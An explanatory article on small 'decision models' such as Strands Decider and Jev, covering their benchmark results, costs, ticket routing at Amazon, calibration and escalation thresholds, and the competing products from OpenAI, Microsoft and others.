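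The press reports don't name the measure behind AWS's 23.2 and 84.3, but it is almost certainly pair accuracy. Random guessing gets 39.6% of individual cases right, so a large model is unlikely to get only 23.2% of them right. The 23.2 is also close to the 25% to 27% pair accuracy of other decision models of the 26B-A4B type.

If so, 84.3 is unusually high for a model that answers in a single pass. The best single-pass model in Zhuang and colleagues' test reached 75.4%, and Jev reached 31.0%. Of the 40 decision models in the test, only a StartLux model that writes out its reasoning on uncertain cases did better, with 86.9%. GLM-5.3, a general-purpose language model, reached 93.5% on a sample of the test when set to reason at greater length. Training on similar problems could explain part of AWS's result. In StartLux's experiments, adding related training examples raised a model's accuracy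 on one of the test's 13 kinds of problem from 61.5% to 75.8%. AWS published its training data, so outsiders can check it for such examples.

The test also included a later build of the small Qwen-based model, Strands Decider 2B v21. It got 42.3% of the individual cases right, barely better than guessing. Its pair accuracy was 5.5%, below the 16.1% expected from random guessing, because a model that misses the decisive detail tends to give the same answer to both cases, which always fails. Many of the problems involve sums, dates or long lists of rules, and almost all the models with two billion parameters or fewer did about as badly. The 2B model is a poor choice for checking whether an order stays within a budget, though it may still be good at sending tickets to the right team.

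The most useful comparison for users of the October model would be with version 2's E2B model, the closest in size, but Faisal and 杨 give no scores for it. 杨 says only that the next size up, E4B, improved noticeably.

### The routing test

Faisal also reports a test in which, for each request, Strands Decider chose between two of Anthropic's language models, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Sonnet 5.5. This cost 44% as much as using Sonnet for every request and solved 94% as many tasks.

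Judging the router also requires knowing how many tasks Haiku solves alone. Suppose Haiku costs 30% as much as Sonnet. Sending a random 80% of requests to Haiku and the rest to Sonnet would then cost 44% as much as using Sonnet alone, the same as in AWS's test. If Haiku alone solved 85% as many tasks as Sonnet, this random split would solve 88% as many, so Strands Decider's 94% would be better than random. But if Haiku alone solved 93% as many, the random split would also reach 94%, and the router would be no better than random selection.

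## Amazon's ticketing system and when to trust the small model

Two Amazon engineers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large text-writing model from Anthropic, with Strands Decider in one of the world's biggest internal ticketing systems. It labels each ticket with a category. Strands Agents published the case on 9 November 2026.

AWS didn't release version 2 until two weeks later, so the engineers most likely used a first-version model, either the 2B model built on Qwen or one of the four built on Gemma 4.

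### Fifty times cheaper

Faisal reports that, by AWS's account, labelling costs fell by 98% and each call became 78% faster. In the headline of its own post, AWS puts the saving in the "millions". Both claims can be true, but only if Amazon labels a very large number of tickets. At a 98% reduction, saving $2 million would mean cutting the bill from about $2.04 million to about $41,000. If we assume Sonnet cost one cent per ticket, the old bill would have covered 204 million tickets.

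If "78% faster" means that a call takes 78% less time, calls became about 4.5 times as fast, while costs fell fiftyfold. Speed probably improved less than cost because a call includes steps that a new model doesn't speed up, such as fetching the ticket and storing the label.

The 98% cut in the bill also means that Amazon uses the small model for nearly every label. At most about one ticket in fifty can still go to Sonnet, assuming that those tickets are of average length and that the figure covers the whole bill. If Sonnet still labelled 5% of the tickets at the old price, the bill couldn't have fallen by more than 95%.

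Whether that is wise depends on how many labels are wrong. Faisal gives no error rate for either model and doesn't mention fine-tuning or the engineers' time. AWS is also reporting on its own product, used by its parent company. Even a small loss of accuracy could cancel the saving. At a cent per ticket for Sonnet and a fiftieth of that for Strands Decider, Amazon saves 0.98 cents per ticket. If a wrong label costs 50 cents, two extra mistakes per hundred tickets use up the saving. If it takes up five minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, two extra mistakes per thousand are enough.

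A company that wants to repeat the experiment should compare both models' answers with labels that people have checked. Comparing the models only with each other is easier but reveals much less. Suppose Sonnet is right on 95% of tickets and the small model agrees with it on 95%. The small model's accuracy could be anywhere from 90%, if it repeats all of Sonnet's mistakes and adds its own, to 100%, if it disagrees only where Sonnet is wrong and is right each time. Ticket queues produce some checked labels in normal use, because people move misrouted tickets to the right team. But they may not correct a wrong label that causes no trouble, so a company still needs to check a random sample.

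### The price of the alternative

Some of Amazon's saving would have come from switching to any small model. In Parikh's comparison of Jev with GPT-5 nano, about $8 of GPT-5 nano's $13 pays for output, so the gap depends heavily on the length of the answer. For his 400,000 queries of 250 input tokens each, the costs would be:

| Tokens written per answer | GPT-5 nano | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5.80 | $4.20 |
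| 50 | $13.00 | $4.20 |
| 500 | $85.00 | $4.20 |

Most of the reason to switch from GPT-5 nano disappears if it answers with a short code instead of JSON. Letting it reason before answering costs twenty times as much as using Jev. Parikh seems to get the lower figure of $8.50 by applying the discount for repeated input to all 250 tokens. Only the instructions repeat in a ticket queue, so the real saving would be smaller.

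Running Strands Decider locally has no price per token, but the hardware costs money even when idle. At 115 milliseconds each, 400,000 decisions take just under 13 hours on an RTX 3090. If the card rents for 30 cents an hour, they cost $3.83, slightly less than Jev charges. Renting the card for a month costs $216, which would buy more than 20 million of Parikh's queries from Jev. A company with a few hundred thousand tickets a month would need another reason to run the model locally, such as keeping its data in-house or already owning a suitable computer.

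All these price differences are tiny compared with the cost of mistakes. At 50 cents per wrong label, 18 fewer mistakes in 400,000 decisions would save about as much as the $8.80 difference between Jev and GPT-5 nano.

### When to ask a larger model

A company can let the small model answer each ticket first and pass uncertain cases to a larger model or a person, which is called *escalation*. The difficulty is deciding how much uncertainty should trigger escalation.

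Suppose a wrong decision costs *L*, asking the larger model costs *c*, and the larger model is wrong at a rate *e*. The small model has given its top answer a probability of *p*. Keeping that answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Escalating costs *c* for certain, plus an expected *eL* for the larger model's mistakes. Keeping the answer is at least as cheap when

(1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *c* + *eL*

which rearranges to

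*p* ≥ 1 − *e* − *c*/*L*

The threshold doesn't include the small model's own price because the company has already paid it. With *c* = $0.01, *L* = $0.50 and *e* = 0.05, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93. At a probability of 0.90, keeping the small model's answer has an expected cost of 5 cents, compared with 3.5 cents for escalating, so the ticket should go to the larger model. At 0.95, the expected cost of keeping the answer falls to 2.5 cents, so the company should keep it.

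This is a version of Chow's reject rule, which C. K. Chow developed in work on character recognition published in 1957 and 1970. The rule was for machines that could decline to identify a character they were likely to get wrong. Declining had a fixed cost, which here is *c* + *eL*. Parikh applies the rule to what he calls a "decision hierarchy", by analogy with computer memory, where a processor checks a small, fast store before a larger, slower one.

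The threshold changes with the stakes and with who gives the second opinion:

| Decision | Who checks | *c* | *L* | *e* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a tag that users can ignore | larger model | $0.01 | $0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Label a ticket | larger model | $0.01 | $0.50 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Close a customer's account | larger model | $0.01 | $500 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Close a customer's account | person | $2.00 | $500 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

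The threshold never rises above 1 − *e*, however much a mistake costs. If the small model has a 96% chance of being right, there is no point in replacing its answer with one from a model that is right 95% of the time. Decisions with expensive mistakes need a more accurate checker, and paying a person $2 to check is worthwhile before closing an account. For an ordinary ticket label, where a mistake costs 50 cents, the threshold for using a person is negative, so the company should never pay for that check.

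Some mistakes often cost more than others, but the rule treats them all the same. Suppose a model gives "billing" 0.95 and "stolen account" 0.05, and that missing a stolen account costs $100. Sending the ticket to billing then has an expected cost of $5, so the ticket should go to a person even though 0.95 is above the threshold for ordinary labels. A program can do this calculation for every option because a decision model returns all the probabilities. It must use those probabilities, not the separate "confidence" number that some models also return.

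Escalating only the hard tickets to the larger model can cost less than using either model alone. Suppose 70% of tickets are easy, and the small model gets 98% of those right but only 70% of the rest. Keeping all of the small model's answers would cost 5.2 cents per ticket in mistakes, and sending every ticket to the larger model would cost 3.5 cents. If the small model's probabilities separate the easy tickets from the hard ones, keeping its answers on the easy tickets and escalating the rest would cost 1.75 cents per ticket on average.

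### How good is the second opinion?

That last figure is based on a 5% error rate for the larger model on escalated tickets, which is probably too low. The small model escalates difficult tickets, and many of them will be difficult for the larger model too. If the larger model is wrong on 15% of them, the combined cost rises from 1.75 cents to 3.25 cents, barely below the cost of using the larger model for everything. The *e* in the rule should therefore be measured on escalated cases, not taken from the larger model's benchmark average.

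*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested escalation from Jev to OpenAI's GPT-6 on tasks in which a model judges text written by other models. With a threshold of 0.8, the results on four sets of judgments were:

| Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Share sent to GPT-6 | Accuracy with escalation | Accuracy if the same share were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | 92.5% | 15.1% | 94.2% | 92.8% |
| 81.0% | 93.1% | 45.1% | 88.9% | 86.5% |
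| 87.3% | 88.4% | 11.2% | 88.0% | 87.4% |
| 88.6% | 90.0% | 14.8% | 90.0% | 88.9% |

Escalation beat random selection every time, so Jev's probabilities helped find its mistakes. In the top row, the combination was better than either model alone, which can happen only if the two make different mistakes. In the bottom row, the combination matched GPT-6 while sending it about one case in seven.

A threshold of 0.8 worked well on the other tasks but was too low for the one on which Jev scored 81.0%. GPT-6 received almost half the cases in that set, yet the combination still scored about four points lower than GPT-6 alone. Since GPT-6 answers the escalated cases either way, the whole gap comes from the 55% that Jev kept. Jev must have been nearly eight points less accurate than GPT-6 on those cases.

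*Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early research on Jev and similar models, describes the same limits. Escalation corrects few mistakes when the larger model makes the same ones, and thresholds that work on one set of examples don't always work on new ones. The review also found that a model's confidence is a much poorer guide to whether it is right when an input is designed to mislead it. This is a risk for an agent that screens messages from strangers, because an attacker will try to cause the confident mistakes that escalation misses.

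### When 0.93 isn't 0.93

The rule treats *p* as the true chance that the answer is right. If the model is badly calibrated, the algebra still holds but *p* is wrong.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives an extreme example of overconfidence. A Gemma model it compared with Jev gave its top answers an average probability of 0.936, but only 72.8% of them were right. An average answer from that model would pass the 0.93 threshold. If 27.2% of such answers are wrong, keeping one has an expected cost of 13.6 cents, almost four times the 3.5 cents for escalating it. We can't infer from this how well the Gemma versions of Strands Decider are calibrated, since AWS trained those specifically for decisions.

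Jev was better calibrated, but its average top probability still exceeded its accuracy on 20 of the study's 22 datasets. Overconfidence is the more dangerous error here because it makes a program keep answers it should escalate, while underconfidence only wastes money on unnecessary escalations, at a cent each in this example.

Random variation does less harm than a consistent bias. Daly saw Jev's confidence vary between identical requests, but the resulting action never changed. Near the threshold, keeping and escalating cost almost the same, so a small random error in *p* costs little. If a ticket's true probability is 0.90 and the model happens to return 0.94, the company keeps an answer it should have escalated and loses an expected 1.5 cents. If the model consistently returns 0.94 for tickets whose true probability is 0.70, the company loses an expected 11.5 cents on each one.

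A good average can also hide large errors on particular tasks. *Typed Decision Models* cites a test of Jev on detecting misbehaviour by AI systems. The average gap between Jev's probabilities and the true rates was 0.047 on the pooled data, but the median gap on individual benchmarks was 0.168, because Jev's average probability didn't match how common misbehaviour was in each. In the pooled data, probabilities that were too high on one benchmark cancelled out those that were too low on another. A company that pools tickets from all its departments could likewise conclude that a model is well calibrated when it isn't for any single department.

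Thresholds don't transfer reliably between models either. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested several models on specialist examination questions and descriptions of patients. At the same threshold, the answers accepted from Microsoft's decision model contained more errors than those from Clef, a model from the internet company Cloudflare. Calibration also differed between the two tasks, although the patient descriptions covered only 52 cases.

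The rheumatology study also gives a reason not to dismiss the probabilities that large text-writing models state in words. For the small text-writing models that the study ran locally, these probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were right. But GPT-6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, was right every time it stated a probability of at least 0.90. On the patient descriptions, that covered 44% of the cases, or about 23. Getting 23 out of 23 right is consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show that a 0.93 threshold would be safe in a clinic.

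### Setting the threshold from real tickets

One remedy is to correct the probabilities with labelled examples before using them. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) tested Jev and other models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search. Before correction, none of the models produced probabilities that were calibrated against human assessors' judgments. After correction, the probabilities were useful for deciding how many documents to return for each search, which a ranking alone can't determine.

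A company can also skip the correction and choose the threshold directly. It needs a few hundred tickets with known answers, on which it adds up what each threshold would have cost. Here is an invented example with 500 tickets, 50 cents per mistake and 3.5 cents per escalation, including the larger model's mistakes:

| Threshold | Tickets kept | Mistakes among them | Tickets escalated | Total cost |
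|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 500 | 60 | 0 | $30.00 |
| 0.80 | 420 | 30 | 80 | $17.80 |
| 0.93 | 350 | 16 | 150 | $13.25 |
| 0.98 | 250 | 5 | 250 | $11.25 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 0 | 500 | $17.50 |

The formula gives a threshold of 0.93, but this model is overconfident. Of the 100 tickets with probabilities between 0.93 and 0.98, it got 11 wrong, so escalating them is worth the money. The best of these thresholds is 0.98. The method works even if the probabilities are far too high, as long as the model makes fewer mistakes when its probabilities are higher.

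Saha and Husain recommend using five-fold cross-validation to check the threshold on tickets that weren't used to choose it. This method splits the tickets into five parts, chooses a threshold on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats until each part has been used for testing. They used 100 records of an apartment-leasing agent's conversations and actions, some with errors such as a failed booking.

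Husain and Saha also suggest setting minimum standards before looking for the best threshold. For an automatic alert, they would want at least 80% of alerts to flag real problems and at least 80% of real problems to trigger an alert. Three of their six models, from Perplexity, Liquid AI and OpenAI, could meet both standards. If no threshold meets both, the company needs a better model or a clearer question, because adjusting the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other.

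Tests before launch aren't enough, because tickets change when a company introduces a product or reorganises its teams. People and larger models see only the cases in which the small model was unsure, so nobody notices when it starts giving wrong answers with high confidence. Checking a random 1% of the answers that aren't escalated reveals these errors with little extra work. With 100,000 such tickets a month, that is 1,000 checks, enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

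### When the right answer isn't on the list

Suppose an employee writes, "I think someone has my password", and the available teams are hardware, software and payroll. The correct team, security, isn't on the list. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the model might give "software" 0.96, which is above the 0.93 threshold. The program would then send an urgent security problem to the wrong team without asking anyone.

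The 0.96 may be reasonable as a comparison of the three teams on offer, but it isn't the probability that software is the right team. A few tickets whose correct team isn't on the list can make a good threshold unsafe. If answers with a stated probability of 0.96 are right 96% of the time when the correct team is listed, but 4% of those tickets belong to an unlisted team, then only 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, of the answers are right, which is below the threshold. A calibration test won't reveal the problem if the company built it only from tickets that fit the list.

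Escalation alone doesn't solve this. If the program gives the larger model the same three options, that model can't choose security either, and *e* for these tickets is 100%. The program needs to either let the larger model reject all three options or send the ticket to a person.

With a "none of these teams" option, the program can send tickets that fit no listed team to a person. A separate option for missing information is often useful too, because those tickets need a different response. A ticket that reads "It's broken again" may belong to one of the listed teams, but it has too little information for any model to identify which, and using a larger model would only add expense. The program should ask the employee what is broken. Similarly, in Daly's design for checking code changes, the program goes back to search for more evidence when some is missing, but sends other unresolved problems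 to an investigation or a person.

The rheumatology study recommends including an explicit "not documented" or "other" answer for clinical use and evaluating how models use it. A model may almost never choose this option, or may choose it whenever a ticket is slightly unusual. Developers can test for both problems by taking a few hundred tickets they have already labelled, removing the correct team from the list and counting how often the model picks "none of these". They then restore the correct team and count again. They should also try the option in different positions, since some small models are sensitive to order.

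The other way around a closed list is to ask a separate true-or-false question about each team, but this can reduce accuracy. The Jev benchmark included a task with 28 possible emotions, of which usually only one or two apply to a text. Jev answered each question in isolation, so it could not take into account that a text with ten emotions would be unusual. Setting a separate threshold for each question, using 1,000 labelled examples, recovered much of the lost accuracy. That may be reasonable work for a ticket queue with four teams. With hundreds of categories, some of them rare, a single choice question with a tested "none of these" option is more practical.

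## Competing decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others

In September 2026, a company that wanted a decision model could choose between Jev and a few open imitations. By late November, it could also choose products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Perplexity, or one of dozens of open models. The largest AI companies mostly charge per token for access to a model on their own servers, whereas anyone can download Strands Decider 2B and run it for the cost of the hardware.

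### OpenAI's Decisions API

OpenAI announced its Decisions API on 29 September, two days before the AWS release, as Goldstuck (2026) reports in *Signpost*. Through this interface, other programs can send requests to GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. OpenAI gave a response time of about 150 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of Luna's response time through the ordinary API, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争*. When the service became generally available on 22 October, OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) described it more cautiously as "up to 10x faster".

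OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output, and its service accepts images, which Jev doesn't (Willison, 2026, *Release*). At that price, Parikh's 400,000 queries of 250 tokens each would cost $10, compared with $4.20 for Jev. With OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol, the input alone would cost $400, at the $4 per million tokens that Goldstuck gives.

A single request can contain up to 400 questions. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also quotes an early customer, the document-storage company Box, which used the service to route insurance certificates. The service chose routes about five times faster than the ordinary API, with the same accuracy, but Box tested only 30 certificates, too few to reveal a difference of a few percentage points.

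### Microsoft changes its base model

Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 on 9 October. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft made the model by further training Qwen3.5-9B, a larger relative of the model inside Strands Decider 2B. Microsoft charges $0.042 per million input tokens for Microsoft-Decision-1, the same as TypeSafe charges for Jev, and has not released the weights.

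The main claim for Microsoft-Decision-1 is accuracy. It averaged 83.5% on 36 benchmarks with 147,137 questions, compared with 82.3% for Jev, according to PyTorchKR's *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. With that many questions, the gap is probably not due to chance. But Microsoft chose the benchmarks, and a day later its model came seventh of 14 hosted models on JevBench, behind both Jev and OpenAI's service. Which model is more accurate evidently depends on the tasks, so a lead of 1.2 points is a poor reason to prefer one to the other.

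Reports of Microsoft's speed claim differ. Jaloza says the model is 4.5 times faster than the runner-up, Quyet-1.0-Large, while Smith says it was 2.5 times faster than the runner-up, H2O-Lightning-4B. Both could be right if one of these models was the runner-up in accuracy and the other in speed. Otherwise, Microsoft must have changed its comparison within four days.

At the launch Microsoft planned to move to its own MAI models and OpenAI's. But its next version, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, released on 18 November, uses Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the same base as the largest first-version Strands Decider. Microsoft (2026) says the new version accepts images and is more than twice as fast as the first. The change of base could account for much of the speedup, because the Gemma model uses only 3.8 billion parameters per token, compared with nine billion for the Qwen model. The new version's average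 accuracy of 78.8% is lower than the first's, but the two averages aren't comparable because Microsoft used 102 benchmarks instead of 36.

The new model still costs $0.042 per million tokens if Microsoft can process the request anywhere. The price rises to $0.046 if processing must stay in the United States, and to $0.050 if it must stay in the European Union or the Asia-Pacific region. A European company would pay 19% more to keep its data in the region, which it could do with Strands Decider at no extra charge.

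### Google and the smaller makers

Google released its own decision model on 11 November. By then, AWS had already built four Strands Decider models on Google's Gemma 4.

Liquid AI offers a hosted model, d1, and a smaller version with open weights, d1-3B. It recommends d1-3B for jobs such as routing, moderation and checking what an agent is about to do. Perplexity makes Perplexity Decider. Zhuang and colleagues list the decision models from Perplexity and Cloudflare among those with open weights.

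Shanghai AI Lab's Intern-Decision is the closest rival to Strands Decider 2B. Its three open-weight versions have 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters and are based on Qwen3.5. Unlike the AWS model, it accepts images and keeps the part of Qwen that predicts words. The software writes a JSON form with a blank for each answer, assigns every option a letter and reads the probabilities of those letters at all the blanks in one forward pass. *Intern-Decision* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2B version answers three questions about a short text in about 34 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a fast consumer graphics card.

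The 4B version of Intern-Decision averaged 90.0% on seven sets of questions, compared with 88.7% for Jev. The comparison favours Intern-Decision, because four of the sets come from collections that also supplied some of its training data. The other three come from JevBench, whose categories the team followed when it generated more training examples. On JevBench's hardest tier, the 4B version got 82 of 111 questions right (74%), about the same as Jev's score in September. Its lead on the seven sets may therefore come mainly from their similarity to its training data.

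Zhu and colleagues also tested calibration on 96 puzzles with exact answers, which avoids the need for thousands of real cases. One is the Monty Hall problem, in which a player picks one of three doors and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door that is empty. The prize is behind the remaining door with a probability of 2/3. A model that gives that door a probability of 1 has picked the likelier door but is overconfident. Its expected Brier score, summing the squared errors for both closed doors, is 0.67, compared with 0.44 for a model that returns 2/3. Intern-Decision averaged 0.628 on the full set and 0.550 after temperature scaling. A developer could test Strands Decider on the same kind of puzzle in an afternoon, although good results wouldn't guarantee good probabilities on practical tasks such as handling support tickets.

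### How the AWS model differs

| Model | Base model or size | Access | Price per million input tokens | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Decider 2B | Qwen3.5-2B | open weights | free to run locally | third in its size class on JevBench |
| Jev | undisclosed | hosted | $0.042 | first on JevBench in September |
| OpenAI Decisions API | GPT-6 Luna | hosted | $0.10 | up to 10 times faster than ordinary Luna |
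| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Qwen3.5-9B | hosted | $0.042 | 83.5% on 36 benchmarks |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | hosted | $0.042 to $0.050 | 78.8% on 102 benchmarks |
| Intern-Decision-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | open weights | free to run locally | 90.0% on seven sets of questions |
| Liquid AI d1-3B | 3B parameters | open weights | free to run locally | – |
| Perplexity Decider | – | open weights | – | met both of Husain and Saha's standards for alerts |

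The percentages come from different tests, so they don't rank the models.

Strands Decider offers more privacy and control than the hosted services. Texts stay on the company's machines, and the model works without an internet connection. A downloaded copy also stays the same until its owner replaces it, whereas a hosted model can change or disappear. This matters to a company that has spent weeks choosing thresholds for one version.

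None of these advantages is unique to AWS, because Intern-Decision, Kev and d1-3B have them too. A company that has decided to run a small model locally should test several on its own cases. It should also test a larger one if its hardware allows. The three sizes of Intern-Decision had identical training data, so they show fairly cleanly what extra parameters add. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a benchmark of Jev and its imitators, the two larger sizes scored as follows on sets of 200 questions:

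| Test | Intern-Decision 2B | Intern-Decision 4B |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, on social stereotypes | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| CommunityBench | 45.0% | 66.0% |
| Global opinions | 33.5% | 41.0% |

The 4B model scored 11 and 21 points higher on the first two tests, large gains for about four extra gigabytes of weights. The gain on the third test could be due to chance. Strands Decider 2B has the same base model as the smaller Intern-Decision, so its small size probably lowers its accuracy on similar questions.

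### Future Shock tries five models

*When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026), written for the AI newsletter Future Shock, compared Jev with four newer models: Microsoft-Decision-1, Perplexity Decider, and Cloudflare's Clef and Clef Flash. The comparison didn't include Strands Decider.

The newsletter Future Shock wanted to put important news stories at the top of its editors' queue. It took 220 old stories, 79 of which its own process had marked as important, and counted how many of the 79 each ranking put in the top half. A random order would have put about 40 there. Jev's saved answers put 49 there, and Perplexity Decider put 56. But two scores the newsletter already used put 57 and 64 there, so it had no reason to switch to either model.

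A second test compared Jev with the newsletter's current rules on 169 stories. The rules put 50 of the 59 important stories in the top half, and Jev put 39 there. Both tests favour the existing system, because the labels came from the newsletter's own earlier decisions. If Jev gave a high rank to a story the editors had wrongly dismissed, the test counted that against Jev. The results still show that a general decision model can perform worse than simple rules written for one job.

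In another test, the models had to judge whether a rule and some incomplete facts were enough to answer a question. Jev recognised only three of the 120 cases where they were enough, though it never called the information sufficient when it wasn't. Clef Flash gave all 120 a probability below 0.5, so a program using the usual 0.5 threshold would have rejected every one. But Clef Flash was the best of the five at ranking answerable cases above unanswerable ones, and Jev was the worst, so a lower threshold might make Clef Flash useful for this task but would help Jev less. Zinner didn't try other thresholds.

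Future Shock also tested the four newer models on lists from which the correct answer was missing. All four chose "none of these" every time, even with the options reversed. A harder version had two ways to decline, one for a missing answer and one for insufficient information:

| Model | Recognised insufficient information | Recognised a missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
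| Clef Flash | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Perplexity Decider | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Clef | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Twelve cases are enough to show that Clef has a problem here, but too few to show that the other models are safe. A model that is right only 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all 12 right. Telling the two kinds of ticket apart matters because they need different responses. A company that plans to use Strands Decider for a ticket queue would have to run the test itself, preferably with a few hundred cases.

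### Reasoning before the decision

A model that answers in a single pass has limited ability to do arithmetic or apply several rules in sequence. PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use a product, tried to fix this with Jeeves, a decision model that reasons before it chooses. The StartLux model that came first among the 40 decision models in the DecisionPivot test also reasons first on uncertain cases.

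The reasoning brings back the delay of generating text, which decision models were meant to avoid. Suppose a single-pass decision takes 65 milliseconds and each reasoning token adds 10 milliseconds. Two hundred reasoning tokens would then add two seconds, making the decision about 32 times slower. If the model reasoned on only one case in five, the average would be 465 milliseconds, about seven times slower than a single pass.

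Reasoning can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. Once a model has written "the total is over the budget", it will give "no" a probability close to 1, whether or not it added up the total correctly. The probability then measures how well the answer fits the reasoning, not how likely the reasoning is to be right. StartLux therefore trained its model to keep its probabilities calibrated when it reasons.

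A company that already has a larger model to fall back on can instead escalate a decision by having the small model reason about it. This keeps the data on the company's machines, but the small model has to correct its own mistakes.

### One request format, different numbers

Many of the new models accept requests in the format that TypeSafe designed for Jev. Microsoft also copied the end of the web address, "/systemone". k33g reports that llama.cpp, llmman and Ollama, popular programs for running models locally, use "/v1/systemone" for decision models too. Developers can therefore often switch models by changing only the address and the model's name. OpenAI uses its own format, in which a noul question is called a "predicate", but the three question types are the same, and a little code can translate between the formats.

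The shared format makes it easy to try a new model, but the numbers in the response may not mean the same thing. In k33g's example, a wizard faces an ogre with a raised club, and d1-3B gives the spell "shield" a probability of 0.878 out of five options. It also reports a confidence of 0.848. The entropy formula that fits Snowflake's model and Jev's choice questions would give 0.67. A different formula fits exactly:

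confidence = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *p* is the probability of the top option and *k* is the number of options. The result is 0 if the model is guessing and 1 if it is certain. The same formula gives 0.27 for Jev's score question about the curly fries, so TypeSafe may use it for score questions.

The difference can change what a program does without causing an error. For the support ticket with a probability of 0.90 for billing, the entropy formula gives a confidence of 0.64 and the other formula gives 0.85. A program that escalates every ticket with a confidence below 0.80 would send this one to a person if it used the entropy formula but handle it automatically if it used the other, even though the model's judgment is the same. The developer can avoid this problem by using the probability instead of the confidence, but still has to check the new model's calibration.

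Jev answers each question in a request separately, but Intern-Decision puts all the questions in one sequence, so earlier questions can affect the answers to later ones. Adding a question about urgency might therefore change which team gets the ticket. Intern-Decision's server allows 16 questions per request and up to 62 options per question, whereas Jev allows 255 options. A program that chooses among 100 tools would work with Jev and Strands Decider v2 but not with Intern-Decision.

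### How much developers use them

The best public evidence of demand covers Jev's first day. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that nearly 13% of Vercel's paying teams tried it that day, about twice the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and more than six times the share for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. These teams may have sent only one test request each, and Vercel called lasting adoption "the next test".

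According to one claim, decision models handled one in four AI requests on Vercel's gateway in October. Vercel's launch figures can't confirm this, because they count teams instead of requests and stop in September. Even if the claim is right, decision models would account for a much smaller share of spending. For example, if one request in four were a 500-token decision at Jev's price and the other three each used 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision would cost about 0.002 cents and the other three requests nine cents in total. Decision models would then earn about 0.02% of the spending.

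Developers on the gateway also switch models quickly. AI models have a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, according to *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026). This may mean that a model's traffic halves every six weeks. Some customers presumably switch to a newer model from the same company, so the figure doesn't show how many go to a competitor. But an early lead is still easy to lose in this market, and a shared request format makes it easier.

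### Wide demand or an easy copy?

The rush of similar models might mean that many companies want cheap automated decisions, or that the method is too easy to copy to be worth much to any one company. *Amazon випускає власний клон Jev, оскільки моделі прийняття рішень заполонили мережу* (Сизов, 2026) presents both arguments.

Brooker doesn't expect the big AI labs to dominate the field, because building something useful for a smaller market costs only hundreds or thousands of dollars. His own quickly built model supports this view, since it briefly led JevBench for models of its size. Zhu and colleagues needed only 17,880 examples to train Intern-Decision. Much of the underlying method is also older than Jev. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists the new models as one of five families, alongside text classifiers that date back to BERT.

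Almeida thinks people underestimate how hard it is to make a truly intelligent model, and said in early October that TypeSafe had no real competition. The weaker imitations' results on the BBQ test in *General Decision Models* support his view. Accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 96.5%, and three of the eight models in one group scored below the 33% expected from guessing. So the format is easier to copy than the quality. On JevBench in October, Jev beat models from OpenAI and Microsoft, which have far more money and staff.

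That lead may not last. By 23 November, ten weeks after Jev's launch, AWS was reporting that its largest model scored far above Jev on DecisionPivot. One benchmark doesn't show which model is better overall, and TypeSafe can improve Jev too. But TypeSafe has to persuade customers to pay for Jev when AWS's free model can match it on at least some tasks.

The low price makes this harder. To earn $100 million a year at $0.042 per million tokens, TypeSafe would have to process about 2.4 quadrillion tokens. At 500 tokens per decision, that is about 13 billion decisions a day. By Jevons' argument, demand for cheap decisions could eventually reach that level. But if several companies sell nearly interchangeable models, competition will pass most of the benefit to their customers.

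Both readings can therefore be true, and the evidence so far fits them. Demand looks real, though nobody has shown how long it will last, and no company has secure control of the method. This is a bigger problem for TypeSafe, which investors valued at $7.5 billion largely because of Jev, than for AWS or Microsoft. AWS and Microsoft can profit from renting out computers and selling other AI services even if the decision model earns almost nothing.
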